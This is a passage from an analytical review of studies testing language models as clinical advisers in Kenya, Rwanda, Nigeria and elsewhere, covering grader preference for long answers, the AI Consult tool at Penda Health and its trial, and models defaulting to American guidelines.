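The Kenyan doctors' median answer length was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues observed that the graders seemed to prefer the models' structured and comprehensive answers to the clinicians' shorter ones. The Rwandan general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for including what mattered.

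A longer answer may contain more good advice, but graders may also take length and tidy headings as signs of competence and raise every score. One result may reflect this halo effect. The Kenyan doctors scored only 2.99 for understanding the question, although they were reading notes from Kenyan nurses and the researchers had already removed the answers that didn't fit. It seems more likely that some graders took a brief answer as a poor grasp of the case than that the doctors misread the questions so often.

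Scores also rose with length for both models tested in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). The models were told to answer 406 clinical cases concisely, at their usual length or in detail, and the detailed answers were three to four times as long as the concise ones. Each model had the same medical knowledge throughout, so an instruction to write more was enough to raise its score. However, the longer answers may have included more correct points, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of those points from the effect of length.

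Human graders also tended to give longer answers higher accuracy ratings in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (2026), which tested models on a German guideline for hip replacement. When one answer to a question was twice as long as another, its odds of a higher rating were about 16 times as great. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it can't show that length caused the ratings. GPT-4 used about 20% fewer words than GPT-4o but got similar accuracy ratings.

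In the Kenyan study, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote nearly three times as many words as DeepSeek-R1 but scored about the same, which suggests that scores did not keep rising with length. Length might still matter a great deal between 100 and 377 words and very little after that, as it would if graders were looking for a few essential points. The researchers could have tested this by asking the models for 100-word answers, or by giving the doctors a keyboard and enough time to write 400 words.

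Graders can also prefer a shorter answer when the longer one is wrong. An advice service at Hannover Medical School in Germany answers hospital doctors' questions about drugs. Physicians and pharmacists draft each reply, and a senior physician approves it. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 of these replies with ChatGPT-3.5's. All three graders preferred the information in the service's replies, which were shorter, and found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2023 and is far behind the models in the African studies, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

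The Hannover graders identified the model's answers at least 98.6% of the time, despite a blind procedure. Mwaniki and colleagues concede that their own graders may have guessed which answers came from models, based on length and structure, and it is very likely that some did. The graders may also have applied the scale differently, since agreement between pairs was generally slight to moderate, and on some measures barely better than chance. For the models' answers, agreement was low partly because the statistic tends to be low when nearly every score is 4 or 5. This kind of disagreement can't explain gaps of one or two points averaged over hundreds of answers, but a preference shared by the graders could.

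Readers outside a study may also like longer answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal and lower scores meant too short. Doctors' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's 3.4, so the doctors' were further from the ideal. A nurse with patients waiting might prefer shorter answers, because at 200 words a minute, Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer takes about five minutes to read and a Kenyan doctor's takes 30 seconds.

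An answer that lists every reasonable test may look complete to a grader but still be poor advice for a patient who pays for each one. *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* (2025), an article in the University of Melbourne's research magazine Pursuit, describes a comparison in which three chatbots diagnosed more accurately than doctors but recommended unnecessary tests in over 90% of cases and inappropriate drugs in more than half.

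A study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that graders who see only written notes may overrate a model's contribution. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers draft a care plan for each patient and revise it after reading a model's comments. University doctors then read the notes for 59 of the patients, chosen mostly because the original plan was poor or the revision had changed it a lot. They found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. Physicians who had examined the same 59 patients in person found a difference of only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

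The university doctors had more training and may have been better judges of long-term dangers such as high blood pressure, but the clinic physicians had met the patients and could guess whether they would follow a more demanding treatment. The graders in Rwanda and Kenya had only written material to judge from. In Kano, eight of 18 health workers called the model's advice too long and wordy, although the researchers had designed the prompt to keep it concise.

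### Short answers from American volunteers

Hart (2026), in *International Telemedicine Program*, presents short answers more favorably. An American charity lets clinicians in Africa send written cases to volunteer physicians in the United States. Hart gave OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical professionals, the same case notes the physicians had received in 50 past consultations, and recorded which elements each answer contained.

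| Element in the answer | OpenEvidence (of 50) | Physicians (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses or a working diagnosis | 41 | 12 |
| Next steps in diagnosis | 50 | 42 |
| Immediate treatment | 50 | 29 |
| Warning signs | 26 | 4 |
| Concerns about management or follow-up | 37 | 9 |

Hart concludes that the AI's answers were more complete and the physicians' more selective and focused on context, and recommends using both. The counts support the claim about completeness, but the study did not measure attention to context or whether any of the advice was right. "Context-focused" is Hart's interpretation of why the physicians left things out.

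The physicians' selectivity also doesn't always look like good judgment. In 34 of the 50 cases, the African clinician had asked what else might be causing the patient's illness. Only 12 of the physicians' answers explicitly gave one or more diagnoses, so at least 22 of those clinicians received none. Some physicians may have implied a diagnosis through the tests they suggested, but the clinician would have had to infer it.

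These physicians were volunteers based mainly in the United States, not local experts. The person asking for advice had the local knowledge. Hart's study is better evidence about how busy doctors write than about whether models understand African clinics. The doctors in Kenya did have local experience, but they also wrote briefly and left out much of what the graders wanted.

### The doctor a nurse can reach

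Mwaniki and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that their doctors were inexperienced. They chose the kind of doctors who most often supervise nurses in Kenya's public primary clinics and first-referral hospitals, and many such doctors are early in their careers. A nurse who needs help at night is unlikely to reach a family physician with 15 years' experience, but can consult a model at any hour. The researchers expect nurses to do so mainly when they are unsure, which makes a long answer less of a burden.

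On this argument, the models should fairly be compared with the advisers who are actually available, and the results favour the models in that comparison. The argument may be even stronger in Rwanda, where the general practitioners were imitating a telephone-style advice service that community health workers did not have, so a worker's alternative to a model might have been no doctor at all.

The Kenyan alternative is harder to reproduce on paper, because a supervising doctor can ask the nurse to take the patient's temperature again, or walk down the corridor and look. Mwaniki and colleagues also suggest that a low score may reflect sensible allowance for drug shortages, costs and workload rather than a lack of skill. That could explain some omissions, but it fits less well with the doctors' 3.16 for severity of possible harm, because the experienced Kenyan physicians who gave that score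 know about drug shortages.

In studies that give clinicians a model's help, the benefit depends on seniority. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos answered 15 common questions from women, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Median scores for completeness rose from 3 to 4 among the extension workers and nurses but stayed at 4 among the doctors. The median score for fitting the advice to Nigeria rose only among the extension workers, also from 3 to 4.

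Some of the improvement could come from answering each question a second time, or from writing more, since the aided answers were 60% longer. But both explanations also apply to the doctors, who improved least. Even the doctors in this study were fairly junior, with a median of two years in practice.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) found a similar pattern in urgent stroke care. With a model's support, the share of correct treatment decisions rose from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, probably because they were already doing well. If the same holds for primary care, the models' lead in Rwanda and Kenya would be smaller against more senior doctors. Neither country's study included answers from such doctors, so the size of the difference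 is unknown.

The general-purpose models in the two African studies date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones might score higher still, though o3 was already near the top of the five-point scale. Better written advice may not make patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a model's support in a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that the support did not significantly reduce treatment failure after 14 days.

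The missing comparison would have been easy to add for the written task. The six family physicians who graded the Kenyan answers had the experience that most of the doctors lacked, and they could have written answers to a few dozen vignettes for other physicians to grade.

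## AI Consult: a model in use in Kenyan clinics

The doctors in the Kenyan vignette study wrote their advice in a workshop, where no patient depended on it. Clinicians at Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, have used a general-purpose model with real patients since 2024. The company built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic patient record. The tool sends the details of a visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also tested in the Rwandan study, and shows the reply to the clinician.

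Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who are not doctors but diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a year's internship, so the comparison differs a little from the earlier ones. Researchers asked whether local professionals did better with the model's help than without it, and what happened when its advice did not suit local conditions.

| Study | Version of the tool | Period | Material |
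|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and usage data | First | February–September 2024 | 42 staff; logs of 258,106 visits |
| Safety review | First | July–September 2024 | 1,469 patient records |
| Quality-improvement study | Second | January–April 2025 | Almost 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians |
| Randomised trial | Second | April–July 2025 | 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers |

Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, who work for Penda, are co-authors of all four studies, so none is fully independent of the company.

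### From a button to a warning light

In the first version, the clinician pressed a button during the visit and chose one of four requests: a full consultation, a short summary, a treatment plan or, from September 2024, comments on the notes. The software removed identifying details from the record, sent it to GPT-4o and displayed the reply. Penda gave the model instructions about the local setting but did not train it further or use retrieval, so the model could not look up Kenyan guidelines.

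*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of AI Consult rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Clinicians asked for the short summary in 61% of requests and the full consultation in 15%. Penda had added the summary because clinicians found the full reply too long for a busy clinic. Graders in the written studies, however, seemed to like long replies. Some clinicians used the tool only for difficult cases. This weakens it as a safeguard, because a clinician who is confident but wrong won't ask for help.

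*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version in detail. The clinician doesn't have to press a button to use it. Whenever the clinician finishes with a field such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to the model in the background. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow produces a bell that the clinician may click or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the plan unchanged.

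In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. AI Consult flagged the drug as unnecessary with a red alert, and the clinician removed it.

Timing mattered a great deal. Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The company also valued speed over the extra ability of slower reasoning models, and cut the average response time to under three seconds. In a vignette study, a good answer scores the same however long it takes.

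### Two local errors

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 30 Kenyan doctors reviewed the advice given by the first version of AI Consult. All had completed an internship and held a current licence. One doctor read each record, and a second independently read a random 10% of the records. They compared the clinician's original notes, the model's reply and the final notes.

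The reviewers judged that 1,455 of the model's 1,469 replies (99%) followed local guidelines. They found a safety concern in the clinician's original notes in 547 visits (37%), most often an unsuitable drug, and a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of the model's replies (7.8%). These figures suggest that the clinicians could benefit from a second opinion, but they are not a fair comparison of the two, because the model could build on the clinician's questions and examination.

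Fifty replies (3.4%) contained invented or clinically inaccurate statements. Some of these errors involved local conditions. For example, the model flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal. But Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where air pressure is roughly a fifth lower and each breath delivers less oxygen. Healthy people there have somewhat lower readings, so 95% is no cause for alarm.

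This resembles the error of assuming the wrong country. The effect of altitude on blood oxygen is textbook knowledge, and GPT-4o could probably have explained it if asked, but it still applied a sea-level standard. Naming the country would not have been enough to prevent the mistake, because the sea-level standard is correct in Mombasa, on Kenya's coast.

The other error came from the abbreviation "FGC", which clinicians at Penda use for "fair general condition", a stock phrase for a patient who does not look seriously ill. The model read it as "female genital circumcision". In international health writing, FGC usually stands for female genital cutting, so the model chose the meaning that is more common worldwide over the one used in the clinic. This is a clear example of region-embedded knowledge, since the local meaning appears mainly in patients' notes, which are confidential. Written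 test cases are less likely to expose such a gap, because a nurse writing a case for researchers has more reason to spell things out than a busy clinician does.

### How clinicians could complain about advice that was 99% right

The staff Obong'o and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the tool, but said its advice did not always fit Kenya. It sometimes recommended medicines that were unavailable in the country, or tests that clinics of this size rarely do. It did not always account for which antibiotics local bacteria resist. Its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs could differ from the Kenyan protocol. It also mistook Zefcolin, a local brand of cough syrup, for an antibiotic.

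These complaints are compatible with the 99%, partly because clinicians used the tool so often, in 56,050 visits over the eight months. If only 1% of those visits produced advice that broke with local guidelines, that would still be about 560 visits, enough for many clinicians to remember an example. Interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Clinicians rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, which suggests that the problem was uncommon.

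The two studies also looked at different replies. The safety review covered only the full consultation, while the clinicians interviewed mostly used the summary. Advice can also follow a guideline without being practical, since a national guideline may recommend a test that a small clinic cannot do.

The reviewers separately rated whether each reply suited the patient's circumstances and the available resources. In 1,153 records they saw no limitation that required adapting the answer, and in 309 of the other 316 they judged that the model had fully done so. But a patient's notes, like the vignettes, are unlikely to show whether the pharmacy has the drug, so the reviewers could easily have missed a limitation.

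The 99% figure is also lenient because it combines replies that followed the guidelines with those that "mostly" did. A reply could count as a success even if it recommended one unsuitable drug. Only 14 replies failed on guidelines, but 115 contained a potentially harmful recommendation, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful replies must have counted as following local guidelines.

Agweyu and colleagues write that when the advice was inappropriate, it was often because it didn't fit Kenyan primary care, for example because a test was unavailable. Their counts neither confirm nor rule this out. Reviewers put only three of the 115 harmful replies in the category for cultural or contextual problems, but they put 54 in the category for inappropriate medication, which could include drugs unsuitable only in Kenya.

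### Harmful advice in the final notes

The reviewers judged that clinicians had fully adopted 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations and partly adopted 42, so 67 (58%) reached the final notes at least in part. In one case, a clinician followed the model's advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. In another, the clinician overrode an unsafe suggestion, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. Penda's follow-up found no patient who came to harm because of the advice.

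In 118 visits, helpful advice from the model led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in their original notes. In 362 others, they left a risk in place although the model had given useful guidance. Clinicians therefore used helpful advice in about 25% of these visits. The paper reports 22%, apparently because it also counts visits in which the model's reply was no help. On these figures, harmful advice was more than twice as likely as helpful advice to end up in the notes.

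Part of the gap may arise because clinicians often left their notes unchanged, rather than because they were drawn to bad advice. The researchers later audited the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the clinician then changes nothing, the harmful treatment stays in the final notes and can count as adopted advice, whereas changing nothing after a helpful reply counts as ignoring it. Clinicians made no change in response to the model in 62% of all visits, which would by itself create a gap between the adoption rates for harmful and helpful advice.

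The audit covered only the 37 major cases, so it cannot show how much of the 58% comes from inertia. Many of the 37 were judgement calls, and ten came from a single reviewer. Even so, a model that approves a clinician's mistake does some harm, because it removes a reason to reconsider. A vignette study that grades only the model's answer cannot detect this harm, because it gives the model no earlier plan to approve.

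### Writing local facts into the instructions

For the second version, Penda wrote much longer instructions, which Korom and colleagues print in full. Several of the instructions correspond closely to problems that clinicians and reviewers had found in the first version.

| Problem in the first version | Instruction in the second version |
|---|---|
| Took Zefcolin for an antibiotic | Zefcolin is a cough syrup |
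| Suggested tests that the clinics rarely do | Do not count a test as missing if larger facilities normally do it |
| Departed from the Kenyan protocol on fluids for dehydration | Amounts of fluid for children under five, by severity |
| Overlooked local antibiotic resistance | First-line drugs for urinary infections in Kenya, but nothing on resistance |
| Flagged 95% blood oxygen in Nairobi | None |
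| Misread "FGC" | None |

This is an easy way to adapt a model, but it only fixes problems that somebody has noticed. The instructions include the clinics' location, Nairobi, but the model has to work out what the altitude implies. In a survey after the 2025 study, clinicians still asked for the tool to cover locally available drugs and Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-4o, and one of those might allow for altitude without being told to.

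False alarms could also lead clinicians to ignore real ones. A clinician who has learned to dismiss warnings about healthy patients with 95% blood oxygen might also dismiss a warning about a patient who needs oxygen. Early in the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts. The alerts recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not display reliably at that stage.

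### Fewer errors, after coaching

In the 2025 quality-improvement study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the second version. Physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with access made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Judging from these figures, the raters still found a treatment error in about half the visits with the tool.

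OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and the writing, and employed seven of the 18 authors. It also selected the 108 physicians who rated the notes, only 29 of whom were from Kenya. The other 79 judged Kenyan practice with the help of a form listing the tests available at Penda and the diseases more common in Kenya than elsewhere. They may have missed some of the local mistakes that the clinicians complained about.

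The raters also saw only what the clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care, especially in history-taking, where a question the clinician asked but didn't record looks like an omission.

When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of notes, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may have arisen because AI Consult also uses a language model to assess notes, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

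The most useful result for other clinics may be that the tool helped little at first. In the first month, clinicians with access made only 4% fewer treatment errors, which could easily be due to chance. They initially left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then made the alerts more reliable, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so a test of the model alone would not have shown this improvement.

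Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with access, with no similar fall in the other group.

About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This small difference could be due to chance, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients. Of the patients who had received inappropriate medication, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that people who expect medicine are more satisfied when they get it, whether or not they need it. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an antibiotic may therefore give better care but disappoint the patient.

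### The randomised trial

The trial that Agweyu and colleagues published in June 2026 was a stronger test of whether patients benefited. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the second version and 51 without it, then followed up their patients by telephone after 3 and 14 days. They lost contact with fewer than 1% of the patients. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, without knowing which officers had used the tool. A treatment failure meant that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

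Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, but the adjusted result favours working with it. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If failure is more common at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages mix that difference with the effect of the tool. The adjustment is sensible, but an estimate that changes direction because of it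 is weak evidence that the tool helps.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it had little chance of detecting a smaller benefit. Their estimate of the true effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large harm is unlikely but a modest benefit is still possible. The trial was even less able to detect differences in rare events. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across both groups, and an independent review attributed none of them to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

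The tool improved the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. Part of this improvement may be the model's own writing, because officers could copy its suggestions into the record. There was no clear improvement in more specific measures of care, including correct use of antibiotics, diagnosis of high blood pressure and detection of malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04, not counting the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

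The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 484 of those the officer had followed some or all of the advice. Following the advice only partly seems to have been a bigger problem than ignoring it.

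Experienced local doctors therefore agreed with the model much more often than with the officers who received its advice. But the sample included only red alerts, so it cannot show how often the model gave a green tick to a plan that deserved a warning. In three of the safety reports from the 2025 study, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. One of these involved a woman in early pregnancy who received a drug that is unsafe at that stage.

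Better decisions may also take longer than 14 days to affect a patient's health. In one of the tool's successes in the 2025 study, a clinician had diagnosed a two-year-old with only tonsillitis, though a blood test showed anaemia. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia after a red alert. Even if nobody had noticed the anaemia, a child like this would probably have recovered from the sore throat within two weeks, and the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

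## Medical questions on which countries' guidelines disagree

Any doctor who remembered Nairobi's altitude could have spotted GPT-4o's mistake when it flagged a normal oxygen reading there. Medical skill helps much less when two national guidelines recommend different care for the same patient. Both recommendations are medically sound, and the right one depends on where the patient is. If the question names no country, the answer shows which country's guideline the model follows by default.

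### One stroke patient, two first scans

Suppose a 68-year-old arrives at a hospital an hour after one arm went weak and their speech became slurred. The likely cause is a blocked artery in the brain. Which scan should the doctor order first?

*Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage* (Bazerbachi, 2026), a medical thesis from Lille, describes the disagreement. The French health authority recommends MRI, the most sensitive test for this kind of stroke, while the American College of Radiology recommends a CT scan without contrast dye, which is easier to get. French doctors usually want to see the stroke itself before they start treatment, whereas American doctors mainly want to rule out other causes, such as bleeding, as fast as possible.

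Some of the conflicts are legal. French law requires a test to confirm brain death even when the bedside examination has settled the diagnosis, while doctors in the United States need one only when the examination can't settle it. Advice that no further test is necessary could therefore be correct in the United States but unlawful to follow in France.

For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026), Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues wrote 30 fictitious vignettes, each about a conflict between a US recommendation and one from France, the United Kingdom, Canada or a European society. They tested three general-purpose models: OpenAI's o3, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China. Two co-authors, a trainee with one year's experience in neuroradiology and a certified neuroradiologist with five, judged which guideline each answer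 followed and agreed on 93% of their ratings.

In this design, a model would get three versions of the question about the stroke patient. The first names no guideline, and "CT" counts as following the American one. The other two end with an instruction to use either the French guideline, which makes "MRI" the only correct answer, or the American one, which makes it "CT". A model that always answered "CT" would get one of these last two right.

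### The American answer, in English and in French

Each of the three models followed the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases when no guideline was named. When the researchers translated the vignettes into French, o3 did so in 26 cases, DeepSeek R1 in 25 and Mistral Large in 24. Mistral Large is made by a French company, but it still gave the American answer 80% of the time when answering in French. The differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

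The language test is weaker than it looks, though, because a question in French clearly suggests only the French guidelines, and the main results pool all the countries. When American and British guidance conflict, asking in French gives the model no reason to choose the British answer. These answers also aren't strictly wrong, since the question named no place, but they would be wrong for a doctor in Lille who didn't think to mention France.

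Naming the guideline should have solved the problem, but it helped surprisingly little. The table shows correct answers out of 30.

| What the model received | o3, US guideline | o3, other | Mistral Large, US guideline | Mistral Large, other | DeepSeek R1, US guideline | DeepSeek R1, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline's name | 23 | 11 | 24 | 9 | 26 | 9 |
| Name and web search | 27 | 24 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 15 |
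| Name and full text (PDF) | 30 | 27 | 28 | 24 | 28 | 26 |

When given only the name, the models got 55–58% of the 60 questions right, hardly more than the 50% they would get by always giving the American answer. If the only fault were a wrong default, the name would have corrected it. Apparently the models also could not recall what the other guideline said, so they gave the American answer instead. The last row supports this explanation, because most of the errors disappeared once the models had the text.

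o3 gave the American answer in 27 cases when nobody asked for it, but in only 23 when the prompt named the American guideline. The difference may be chance. It would also make sense if the model had absorbed American practice without a firm record of which document says what.

According to the abstract, the full text restored accuracy above 90% for every model, but the paper's figures are 95% for o3, exactly 90% for DeepSeek R1 and 87% for Mistral Large. The researchers ran the web-search and PDF tests on the companies' public websites and the other tests through developer interfaces, so part of the improvement may be due to the change of setting.

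Bazerbachi and colleagues think the cause is almost certainly the balance of the training data. They are inferring this, since the companies keep that data secret, but it fits the finding that a French and a Chinese model behaved like an American one. They also cite a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which American research made up 30.6% of the citations. No other country's research reached 15%, even in its own national guidelines.

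The researchers chose the 30 cases because the guidelines conflict on them, in a specialty with unusually many guidelines. The cases are therefore not typical, and the result doesn't mean that 90% of a model's imaging advice is wrong for France. On most visits to a Nairobi clinic, Kenyan and American guidance presumably agree, which helps explain how 99% of GPT-4o's replies there could follow local guidelines. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be able to draw on more foreign guidelines.

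### When the prompt names the region

A doctor is more likely to write "I work in France" than to cite a guideline by name, but the neuroradiology study did not test this kind of wording. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer study, did name the region. It used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The US edition follows American guidelines, while the international edition also draws on guidelines from Britain, the rest of Europe, Oceania and elsewhere. Of the 354 topics in the collection, 82 had a paired international edition because recommendations differ between regions, so conflicts are not limited to a few unusual topics.

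A language model compared the paired editions for concrete differences, such as a different diagnostic threshold or first-choice drug, and turned them into 731 patient cases. Each case had one set of correct criteria for the United States and another for the international edition. Seven of Google's Gemini models answered, and an LLM judge decided whether each answer followed the right criteria. The table shows average results, with the first two rows derived from the changes that the paper reports.

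| What the models received | US cases (%) | International cases (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the region | 69.2 | 58.1 | 11.1 |
| Region and web search | 68.8 | 62.3 | 6.5 |
| Region and the matching edition | 82.4 | 77.0 | 5.4 |

Even when told the region, the models therefore still did clearly better on the American cases. Web search helped only on the international cases, probably because the models already knew the American guidance well. When the researchers supplied the wrong region's edition, the models scored lower than they did with no text. A model that follows the text it receives is useful to a hospital outside the United States if that text is the right guideline, but harmful if a search returns an American one.

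Some errors were hard to spot because the answers included local details. On international cases, a model might mention the British health service, tell the patient to call 999 or recommend Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid known in America as lactated Ringer's), but still apply American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. Such details may help explain how o3 could score so well on regional factors in Kenya but follow only 11 of 30 non-American guidelines by name.

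Google's researchers tested Google's own models, and Gemini models also wrote and graded the cases. The grading model agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 answers, but all 200 were on US cases. A doctor in Germany or Kenya may also have to follow national rules that the international edition leaves out. The 5.4-point gap that remained when the models were given the right edition suggests that not knowing the guidance was only part of the problem. The international cases may have been harder, or the models may have defaulted to US practice despite the text.

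Other researchers have started to work directly from national guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) draws on guidelines from China, Australia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada, among other sources. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a retrieval system for Britain's national guidelines. Comparable tests for Kenya or Rwanda are hard to find. A good starting point would be the Kenyan protocol on fluids for dehydration, since GPT-4o's advice sometimes departed from it.

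### Herbal medicine: knowing a practice and endorsing it

Many local practices appear in no national guideline. By one estimate, about 80% of people in Africa rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 130 country-remedy pairs from ten African countries, such as bitter leaf for fever and malaria in Uganda. It includes a remedy only if published research reported results comparable to those of a standard drug. The paper tests five open medical models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but no frontier models.

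The first task was multiple choice. One question was which commonly used medicinal plant is most appropriate for a 25-year-old man from Cameroon with malaria. The options were two plants, dwarf palm and *Spilanthes oleracea*, and two drugs, chloroquine and the diabetes drug metformin. The correct answer was *Spilanthes*. Another version gave only the four options and an instruction to choose the most appropriate.

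Without the patient, the models chose the correct plant 25–39% of the time. With the patient, they did so 48–52% of the time, and Nimo and colleagues conclude that relevant context helps models identify the right remedy. But the full question asks for a plant, and only two of the four options are plants, so a guess between them would be right half the time. Whenever the models did choose a plant, it was the correct one in only 50–58% of cases. The context told them to pick a plant, and they barely knew which. (Two of the models have identical results in every column for this version, so one row may be a copying error.)

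In a third version, the researchers added misleading notes to the options, such as "widely used in rural Southeast Asia" beside *Spilanthes*. Scores rose slightly instead of falling. One likely reason is that this prompt also told the model to choose the "traditional remedy", which was a second hint to ignore the drugs.

The second task measured something closer to preference. Three of the smaller models received a description of a patient and two possible endings, one with a herbal remedy and one with a drug. The researchers compared the average log probability that the model assigned to each ending. The Cultural Bias Score is the share of cases in which the drug's was at least as high:

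CBS = (number of cases where log P(drug | prompt) ≥ log P(herb | prompt)) / (number of cases)

Without further help, the score was about 0.73 for BioMistral and 0.80 for the other two. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Giving the model a role lowered BioMistral's score to about 0.63 but strengthened UltraMedical's preference for drugs. So context changes the answers, but not always in the intended direction.

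A high score is doubtful evidence of bias. Drug names appear in far more text than the Latin names of plants, so a model may assign them a higher probability whatever it has learned about treatment. The drug may also be the better advice, because malaria can kill within days and, as Nimo and colleagues concede, the herb and the drug may not always be equally effective. Their conventional answer, chloroquine, is also questionable, because malaria parasites in much of Africa, including Cameroon, have long been resistant to it.

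A doctor in Kampala should know that a patient with a fever may already have taken bitter leaf at home for several days. Knowing this helps the doctor ask the right questions, but the doctor doesn't have to prescribe the plant. A test could include one question about what people in the area commonly take for a fever, followed by another about what this patient should take. The multiple-choice task only requires the model to identify the plant, and the second task gives it no way to identify the remedy while advising against it.

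*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding cultural detail made models less accurate on medical questions.

### What African exam questions showed in 2024

An older way to look for local weaknesses was to compare exam scores. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) collected 15,275 questions from 621 contributors, most of them in Africa, and tested 30 models. GPT-4o did best on the multiple-choice questions from experts, answering 79% correctly, compared with 88% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78% and 83%.

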